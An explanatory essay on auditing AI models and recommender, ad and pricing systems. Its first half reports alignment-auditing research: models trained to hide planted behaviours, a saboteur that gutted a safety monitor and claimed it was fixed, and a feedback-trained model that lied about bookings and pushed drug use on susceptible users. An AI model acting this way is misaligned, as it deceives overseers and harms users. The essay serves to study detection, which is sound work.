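Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose it, using two methods, one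 more effective than the other, which gave one model for each combination (14 × 2 × 2).

Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against disclosure reduced how often document-trained models disclosed their behaviour, from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% after the more effective training.

The agent could always chat with a model and set that model's standing instructions. In most conditions the agent also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

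| Extra tool | Share of investigations with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

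The three best tools are *scaffolded black-box tools*. They need no access to the model's internals, and they use a helper model (the scaffolding) to write a varied set of prompts, run them all and return the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent made little use of them. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have had the model continue plain text, it never did. The gain therefore came as much from asking many varied questions as from the technique itself.

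Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Trying to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

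This is good evidence that seeing inside a system isn't always better. Access helps only if the auditor can interpret what it shows, and a long list of active components may distract from simpler tests. But the result depends on both the auditor and the access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of such tools. They also didn't give the agent any training data, which had been decisive in the game with human teams.

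The best "black-box" tools also used more access than the usual chat window of a commercial chatbot gives. That window doesn't let people fix the first words of an answer or have the model write their next message. An outsider with only that window would be closer to the 35.5% condition, and might do worse, since the agent could at least change the model's standing instructions.

The choice of tool hardly mattered for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against disclosing it. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

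One of the 14 behaviours resembles a harm that affects only a few users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. But when a scaffolded tool had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated different people. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another, both of which had the weaker training against disclosure. A feed doesn't write its users' messages, so its auditor would need another way to learn which group to examine.

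#### A better internal tool, for some models

An internal tool caught up within months. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. With the add-on attached, a new model derived from the same original often described its own behaviour. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of investigations on AuditBench. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's current figure for its best scaffolded tool is 58.0%, so the two are probably about level.

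Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to the Llama copy from the auditing game. Questioning the model brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. But the objective behind them never appeared in the model's answers. An auditor who found those 16 behaviours would have a useful list of faults but would not know which others to expect.

The add-on is also unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested it on seven hidden behaviours and found that its success ranged from almost perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the researchers had trained the model. The paper proposes instead a separate add-on for each model, made from that model's training data. This covered more of the behaviours, but an auditor could use it only if the company handed over the data.

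AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has something to find. A real auditor must also avoid accusing harmless systems. The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Auditors with internal access classified only one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could also train the models.

### Saboteurs that misbehaved mostly at work

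Anthropic tested its own audit procedure on models that behaved badly in some settings and normally in most others. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They added two models without this training and asked an auditor to identify which of the five were saboteurs.

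The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on tasks that resembled work inside Anthropic, because the researchers had trained them on real examples of such work. Some sabotage spread to other coding tasks, but the researchers saw little sign of it elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that without test material similar to Anthropic's internal work, the saboteurs would be hard to distinguish from the harmless models. An outside auditor wouldn't normally have that material.

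An automated agent first held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 different instructions. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The evidence was sometimes blatant. When the agent asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model removed the patterns the monitor was supposed to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

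The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had flagged the relevant conversations with the other two almost every time, but these flags disappeared when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The harmless models also misbehaved occasionally, so the averages looked similar. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. If he had received only the summary and the averages, as outside auditors sometimes do, he would probably have cleared two of the saboteurs.

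Bowman missed some evidence. When given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, one model completed it with a plan to sabotage Anthropic, but he didn't find this during the game. More importantly, he knew he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs' actions were obviously wrong to anyone who read them. A model that did slightly worse work, and whose failures looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with what it could do, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. Harmful feeds usually pose this harder problem, because no single ranking is incriminating and the harm appears only in aggregate statistics.

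Automated agents can save auditors a lot of work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

### Harm that nobody planted

In all these tests the researchers chose the bad behaviour and trained it in. An older experiment comes closer to harmful optimisation as it might happen at a company. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to get a thumbs up from more of its users, who were played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the answers users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

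The model had begun with safety training and behaved well in nearly every setting. Within a few rounds it was doing serious harm. When it failed to book a ticket, for example, it would tell the user that the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error and gave better feedback.

In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but the researchers made 2% susceptible, meaning that they gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers got the same result when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

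The model singled out a few users without being told to, and they were left worse off. The objective improved, and the other users had no reason to complain. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored no worse than before the training, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have passed it.

The obvious remedies made detection harder. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, which is less likely to strike a reader as wrong.

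Williams and colleagues point out that a check on the kind of conversations used in training might work, but only the company doing the training can run it. If an auditor could read 100 random conversations from the setting where 2% of users are susceptible, the chance that at least one involved a susceptible user would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a careful reader would have a good chance of seeing the problem. If conversations from that setting were only 1% of everything the chatbot did, the auditor would need about 15,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of including one with a susceptible user. An outsider who invents test questions can't calculate these odds, because the questions may not resemble anything a susceptible user would write.

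The experiment depends on the assumption that some users would reward harmful encouragement. The researchers built this into their simulated users and ran no test with real ones. But they found increases in harmful behaviour in several of Google's Gemma models, so the effect isn't peculiar to one model. Training on user feedback is also common. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes developers repeatedly retraining models on new batches of feedback, and cites a disclosure by OpenAI that year about the risk of sycophancy.

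*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes later experiments with real people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how people's beliefs and decisions changed. Auditors who only read conversations can measure the tactics but not the changes in beliefs and decisions.

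In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that developers had not deliberately planted. They train a model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its weights change. A model that already tends to behave that way should learn faster. They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten ways of prompting could not distinguish these models from well-behaved versions, but the brief training could.

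A further test used a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it can't run any. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced such claims, but none that made the model recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached with all of them free. For recommending hard drugs and lashing out at users, the figure was zero.

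To use the method, an auditor needs permission to train the model, and must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a real tendency. Even a correct result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. An auditor testing a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained might learn that the model tends to encourage drug use, but not which users it encourages.

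## What simulated accounts, volunteers and test purchases reveal

Outsiders can audit a live system such as TikTok's or Instacart's by using the product and recording what happens. They create simulated accounts, collect real users' records, buy advertisements to see who receives them, and send shoppers to look up prices for the same items. They aren't allowed to retrain the system's models, and they have no known answer to check their findings against.

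### Accounts that imitate users

With a simulated account, the researcher decides almost everything the platform learns about the user. But the feed adapts to whatever the account does, which makes controlled comparisons hard. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out that nobody can run exactly the same test twice on a system that responds to past activity.

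Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, got round this on TikTok by copying accounts. They recorded the messages TikTok's app sent to the company's servers while one account watched and skipped videos. They then edited the messages to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. In a check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. Researchers could therefore make the copies behave differently and see how their feeds diverged.

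Kaplan and colleagues tested how easily a TikTok user can get rid of a topic. First, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Over the next 200 videos, some copies of the account skipped every video on the topic, while others pressed "Not Interested", a button in TikTok's Share menu. Finally, half of the copies started watching the topic again and the other half kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the copy that started watching again received significantly more of the topic than the copy that kept rejecting it.

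| Topic | Share of feed in the first stage | Share for an account that skipped everything | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Skipping a topic and pressing "Not Interested" both worked for as long as the accounts kept doing it, and "Not Interested" worked better in 10 of the 15 runs. In a preliminary experiment, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested".

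Users have complained that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results don't contradict this, since a drop can be statistically significant and still disappoint people. At 4.75%, someone who wanted no cooking videos would still see one in every 21 videos. The simulated accounts were also more persistent than most people, and had no other interests that could take the topic's place.

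Whether a relapse is harmful depends on the user. Someone who has rediscovered cooking gets what they want, but someone trying to give up gambling gets betting videos after one bad evening. The two could behave identically in the app, so the experiment can't tell them apart.

Simulated accounts give clearer answers when the researcher knows what the right output would be. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these explanations with what the researchers' simulated accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to it. With a real user, the researchers would have had to consider that the person might have forgotten commenting. The finding doesn't show what caused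 the error or that it hurt anyone, but it means auditors shouldn't rely on these explanations to learn how the feed works.

### How the set-up changes the answer

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok. One that lingered on sad videos was getting a stream of depressing content within half an hour. AlgorithmWatch reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such "rabbit hole". *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that TikTok led accounts interested in war or mental health towards extreme content. These results could all be correct, because TikTok may have changed between the tests and the accounts may have behaved differently.

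Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits, which had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. In early 2025, watching a video for longer seemed to matter more, but this depended on the measure. Watching had the strongest effect on which hashtags appeared on recommended videos. But only accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random stood out in how quickly their feeds moved from popular videos to obscure ones, with average popularity falling by 67%, against 18% for the comparison accounts.

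The researchers then requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The data for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gaps. So the audit may have partly compared watching with actions that TikTok had never registered. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the mobile app, but had to get past its encryption.

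Platforms also remove simulated accounts, since scammers and propagandists use them too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so fast that the researchers had to give up. *Why do we need to be bots?*, by Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, describes a similar experience on Facebook. Followers had told a regional German television station that they saw only its crime stories. The station gave the researchers full access to its Facebook page, but the page's statistics didn't show which followers had received which posts. The researchers therefore created 30 accounts that followed only the station. After three days, no two accounts were receiving the same selection of posts. After ten days Facebook had banned them all, and the researchers still couldn't tell whether some followers were shown only crime stories.

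When identical accounts get different feeds, the cause could be chance or an A/B test. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran at least eight synchronised crawls for each setting they examined, to limit the influence of such tests. This suits an auditor who wants to describe the typical feed, but an auditor looking for harmful optimisation would want to find the company experiments that this method treats as noise.

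Chandio and colleagues also found that YouTube's recommendations depended more on the video an account had just opened than on the 32 it had watched before. Two auditors whose accounts had the same history could therefore reach different conclusions if they started from different videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that TikTok personalises comments much more under some kinds of video than under others, so an auditor who tested only the less personalised kinds might find no effect.

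In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) measured how much such choices matter by building a simulated version of Twitter that ranked posts by how likely each user was to like or repost them. They then audited it with different settings and compared its feed with a chronological one.

| Setting of the simulated audit | Median age of posts, chronological feed | Median age of posts, ranked feed | Ratio |
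|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts follow 10 to 100 others | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Accounts follow as many others as real users do | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.8 |
| Accounts read 10 posts per visit | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10.8 |
| Accounts read 50 posts per visit | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 |

The same ranking rule made the posts shown almost six times as old for realistic accounts, but an auditor whose accounts followed few others would conclude that it made them less than twice as old. These figures show how much an arbitrary setting can change an audit's result, although they don't describe the real Twitter, whose system is more complicated.

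The way an auditor groups users can also change the findings. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by their politics, they found that the simulated ranking mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views. An auditor who looked only at all users together might conclude that it favoured the far right, because it showed posts by far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than a chronological feed did. The direction of an effect could also depend on the measure. Ranking increased the number of posts that far-left users saw from one far-left party by 34%, but reduced the number of those users who saw any of its posts by 10%.

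*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulated accounts for checking whether platforms comply with EU law, partly because the accounts can run for weeks with little labour. But it acknowledges that today's simulations are oversimplified and hard to replicate. An auditor can reduce these problems by repeating the test with several plausible settings and reporting all the results, including any that conflict.

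### Records from real users

Data donation gives researchers records of real users' behaviour instead of the invented behaviour of simulated accounts. EU privacy law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, which they can pass to researchers. Other volunteers install a browser add-on that records what a site shows them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their simulation on records from such an add-on, which had 739 active users on Twitter and recorded posts appearing in those users' feeds 16.7 million times.

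Records like these show how unrealistic many simulated accounts are. The volunteers read a median of 30 posts per visit and liked about one post in 180. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of donated TikTok histories in which people left most videos unfinished, yet their own standard simulated account watched every video to the end, up to two minutes.

Real histories can also show how closely a feed follows people's interests. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos TikTok recommended to a user matched interests the user had already shown. They suggest that TikTok may use the other videos to discover new interests or to keep people in the app. AlgorithmWatch reports that, according to internal TikTok documents published by Der Spiegel, the feed deliberately withheld some videos users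 would have liked, because a little frustration made the app more addictive. A donated history would not show whether a dull video was a failed guess, a search for new interests or a deliberate attempt to keep someone scrolling.

Volunteers also differ from other users. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, argues that only people who are enthusiastic about auditing will install a browser add-on. Suppose a feed distresses 10% of its users, and these people are a third as likely as others to volunteer. Only about 3.6% of the volunteers will then be distressed users. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 3.6% instead of 10%.

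Privacy concerns make volunteers harder to recruit. Krafft and colleagues decided against asking Facebook users for their feeds because the users couldn't share the station's posts without also exposing messages from their friends.

Even a representative set of histories would lack a comparison group. If a teenager watches 40 dieting videos a day, the record doesn't show how many she would have watched without the feed's recommendations. She may have come to the app looking for them, or the feed may have turned a passing curiosity into a habit.

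#### Separating the feed's influence from people's tastes

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to solve this by giving simulated accounts real people's viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was tracked for 15 months. They selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each, most of them from people who watched some far-right channels.

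For each sequence, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the remaining 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three ignored that person's choices and followed simple rules. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, another took a random one from that list, and the third took a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's preference as

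preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched.

On average, the accounts that followed the recommender watched less partisan material than the real users, whereas they should have watched more if the recommender were pushing people towards it. The gap was widest for the people who watched the most far-right material. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

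This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, radicalising people in those years. It is weaker evidence about individual taste, because the real users had probably found some of their 60 videos through recommendations, so the formula's measure of preference may include the recommender's earlier influence. Real people also choose among recommendations instead of following a rule, and may pick the most partisan one.

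The panel also let the researchers look for rare users instead of hoping they would volunteer. But even with almost 88,000 people to draw on, they had only 17 sequences in the group that watched the most far-right videos. Someone studying a harm to one user in a thousand would have trouble finding enough people in this panel, even if browsing records revealed who was at risk.

### Advertisements in pairs

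Outsiders have had more success detecting discrimination by advertising systems. An employer who advertises a job on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's algorithm decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. The employer may target men and women equally and still reach mostly men.

An auditor can't prove much by placing one advertisement and counting its viewers. If 70% of them are men, perhaps more men were online that day, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women. The auditor can control for this by running two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, that differ only in the feature under test. Anything that affects both equally can't explain a difference in who sees them.

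*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) dates the first published evidence of biased ad delivery to 2013. In 2019 another team showed that Facebook's own algorithm contributed to the bias. But a company could still argue that it was showing job ads to the people best qualified for the jobs.

In 2021 Imana and colleagues tested this argument by running paired advertisements for similar jobs at companies that employed different proportions of women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where many were women. The jobs required similar qualifications, so if an algorithm selected audiences by qualifications alone, women should have made up about the same share of each audience. On Facebook, women made up a smaller share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement. The researchers found no such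 difference on LinkedIn.

The design works well because the auditor decides beforehand to measure the share of each advertisement's viewers who are women and to compare the two shares. Discrimination law also gives a reason to object to a difference. The auditor doesn't have to interview the viewers or follow them for months, and the samples can be smaller than in the previous examples. If each advertisement reaches 2,000 people, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of five points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

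However, auditors have to rebuild the design for each question. Imana and colleagues needed to know how many women worked for each employer, which wouldn't help with advertisements for housing. Platforms may not report viewers' race, so auditors have inferred it from other information, such as public voter records, which introduces errors. The test also measures only who saw an advertisement, so auditors don't learn who missed out on a job because they didn't see it.

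### The same groceries at several prices

In December 2025 outsiders found that Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, was experimenting on its customers. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests run by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, which published the report, with the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. The groups were checking whether Instacart charged people different prices for the same items.

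The organisations recruited 437 volunteers and held five sessions in September 2025, each covering one Safeway or Target store. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call and filled their online baskets together, following instructions. In the fifth, they sat in one room in Washington, D.C. Everyone in a session chose the same 18 to 20 items and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, which left 193 for analysis.

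About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items with several prices, the highest averaged 13% above the lowest, and for some the gap reached 23%. One basket in Seattle came to $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others. People in the same room also saw different prices, so location couldn't be the cause. In November, a smaller check with 88 volunteers found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

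The organisations found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart. A program that assigned prices at random, as in an A/B test, would produce this result. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to exclude a weak link, and the prices might have depended on something the survey didn't ask about. But Instacart itself had more or less confirmed the A/B-test explanation. In 2022 it had bought Eversight, a company that makes software for testing prices, and it told retailers on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

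This test needed only 193 people, while a study of sleep might need hundreds of thousands. Sleep varies greatly from person to person, so a small effect is hard to see. An online shop with a single price for eggs would show everyone the same number, so even one different price reveals that the price varies. An average session produced about 39 usable submissions. If Instacart had shown a different price to only a tenth of shoppers, a group of 39 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

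The organisations calculated that a family of four that always got the highest total could pay about $1,200 a year more than one that always got the lowest. Most families would fall somewhere in between if Instacart set prices separately for each product and changed them often. The test couldn't show whether the experiments raised prices on average, since some shoppers may have paid less than they otherwise would, and only Instacart and its retailers had the records to check.

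Instacart first replied that the tests helped retailers keep prices affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. But it stopped them two weeks later. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company compared the tests to shops charging different prices at different branches. In a statement quoted in Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart said the tests, which it had run with a small number of retailers, had "missed the mark for some customers".

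On the day the findings came out, Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill to ban the use of personal data to set individual prices. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation, but the agency declined to confirm this. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

Instacart still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions on different customers. Shoppers who don't get a discount pay more than those who do, so some of the same price differences could return this way. The same kind of test could detect them if someone organises it again.

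### When the company knows where outsiders look

A test like the Instacart one works best when the company doesn't know about it beforehand. According to the Reuters report of December 2025 mentioned earlier, Meta knew that Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library for scam advertisements and deleted the ones their searches would have found. It later did the same in other countries. Meta replied that its staff check the library to find scams, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on its platforms.

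That can be true, but the number of scam advertisements may fall much more in the library than on the platform. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 scam advertisements and a regulator's usual searches find 100 of them. If the company deletes 90 of those 100, the regulator sees a 90% fall, while the actual number has fallen by 9%.

Regulators could vary their search terms and keep them secret, or compare the ad library with the ads volunteers see in their own feeds. The second check depends on the platform allowing it. Imana and colleagues note that Facebook shut down accounts belonging to New York University's Ad Observatory, a project where volunteers shared the ads they saw.

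### What the screen leaves out

The clearest findings so far concern a price, the audience for an advertisement and a false explanation. In each case, a large discrepancy appeared within hours or days, and the auditor knew what the proper result was. Outsiders can also detect big changes in what a feed recommends, but often can't say why they happened. They are much less likely to notice a small feed change that nobody has defined as wrong, or one that affects only users who don't resemble the auditors' accounts.

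An auditor studying sports betting can use simulated accounts to find out whether betting videos return after a user has rejected them. If enough people with gambling problems donated their histories, the auditor could see how many such videos they receive. The auditor could also buy pairs of advertisements to test whether a platform sends younger men betting offers more often than other offers. None of this would show whether the videos or offers made anyone lose more money. To find that out, the auditor would have to follow people's spending and compare it with that of similar people who had a different feed, preferably after assigning the feeds at random.

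## What randomised experiments on live platforms have shown

Whether a feed harms someone depends on how they would have fared with a different one. Suppose a woman sleeps six hours a night while using a company's current feed and would sleep seven with an older version. The current feed reduces her sleep by an hour a night, but records of her behaviour can't show this because they cover only the feed she used. Statisticians write the effect on user i as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), where Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with the current feed and Yᵢ(0) the outcome with the alternative. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each user.

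An A/B test can estimate a feed's average effect, but not its effect on any one person. An average of zero may mean that the feed affected nobody, or that it hurt some people as much as it helped others.

In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (2024), Thorburn, Stray and Bengani argue that experiments on the platform itself are the most useful evidence for regulators, because they can show both that a system causes a problem and that a particular alternative would be better. Usually only the company's employees can run these experiments. Academics have sometimes joined in, or found ways to experiment without the company, but they then have less control over the feeds and know less about them.

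### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter began ranking its timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This holdout group still existed four years later, with nearly two million accounts active each day. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users. The researchers worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

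They looked at posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between 1 April and 15 August 2020. For each party they calculated

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the party's posts ÷ share of chronological users who did) − 1

so 100% means that ranking doubled the party's audience. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more from ranking than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives got 176% and Labour 112%. Germany's two main parties did not differ significantly.

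When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap and a party's audience counts each reader once. Suppose each party has two politicians, who reach 100 people each on the chronological timeline, with no overlap, and 200 each on the ranked one. Each politician's amplification is then 100%. If the two left-wing politicians reach the same 200 people on the ranked timeline, their party's audience is still 200 and its amplification is zero. If the two right-wing politicians reach 200 different people each, their party's audience is 400 and its amplification is 100%. An auditor with Twitter's data could therefore report a large political bias or none, depending on the measure.

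People on the chronological timeline still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked timeline and shared. This kind of spillover affects most experiments on social networks. It made the groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Twitter had also been using the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing in response to the experiment.

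The paper measures what people saw, and doesn't show why right-wing parties gained visibility or whether anyone changed their mind. Huszár and colleagues suggest that similar experiments could be used to study misinformation and hate speech. Outsiders would struggle to repeat this experiment because they have no practical way to assemble millions of people who have never had a ranked feed.

### Meta's experiments with academics

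Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. In the best-known one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users took part, along with a separate group on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

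These changes had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reports the same result for two other experiments, one that reduced content from politically like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts. Removing reshares did make people less knowledgeable about the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes an experiment on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom had political advertisements removed from their feeds for the six weeks before the election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation.

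These results are good evidence that none of these changes, made for a few weeks or months in 2020, had a large effect on the average participant's politics. Because participants had used the ranked feed before the experiments began, the results are much weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking had never affected anyone's politics.

#### The control group's feed changed

Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. The changes altered the control group's ranked feed, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

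Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to count views of news articles on Facebook. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may explain much of this gap, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

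The size of the effect can be roughly estimated. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 units. If they applied only from 3 November, it would have shown about 68. On these assumptions, the ordinary ranked feed would still have contained 22–32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The real range is wider, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than 24%.

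The random assignment is still valid despite the dispute. The experiment still estimates the effect of leaving the feed Meta was running that autumn, but readers don't know exactly what that feed was.

Meta cited the study to support its position that Facebook doesn't polarise Americans, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024) reports that the researchers stand by their process and results. They also said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Courthouse News reports that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors but had no right to approve it before publication.

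Guess and colleagues had registered their study plans in advance, but Meta had no equivalent obligation to register changes to its algorithm. The public still doesn't know the timing or exact effects of most of the 63 measures. With a dated log of these changes, outside researchers could have compared the two groups' feeds before and after each one and checked whether any also affected the chronological feed.

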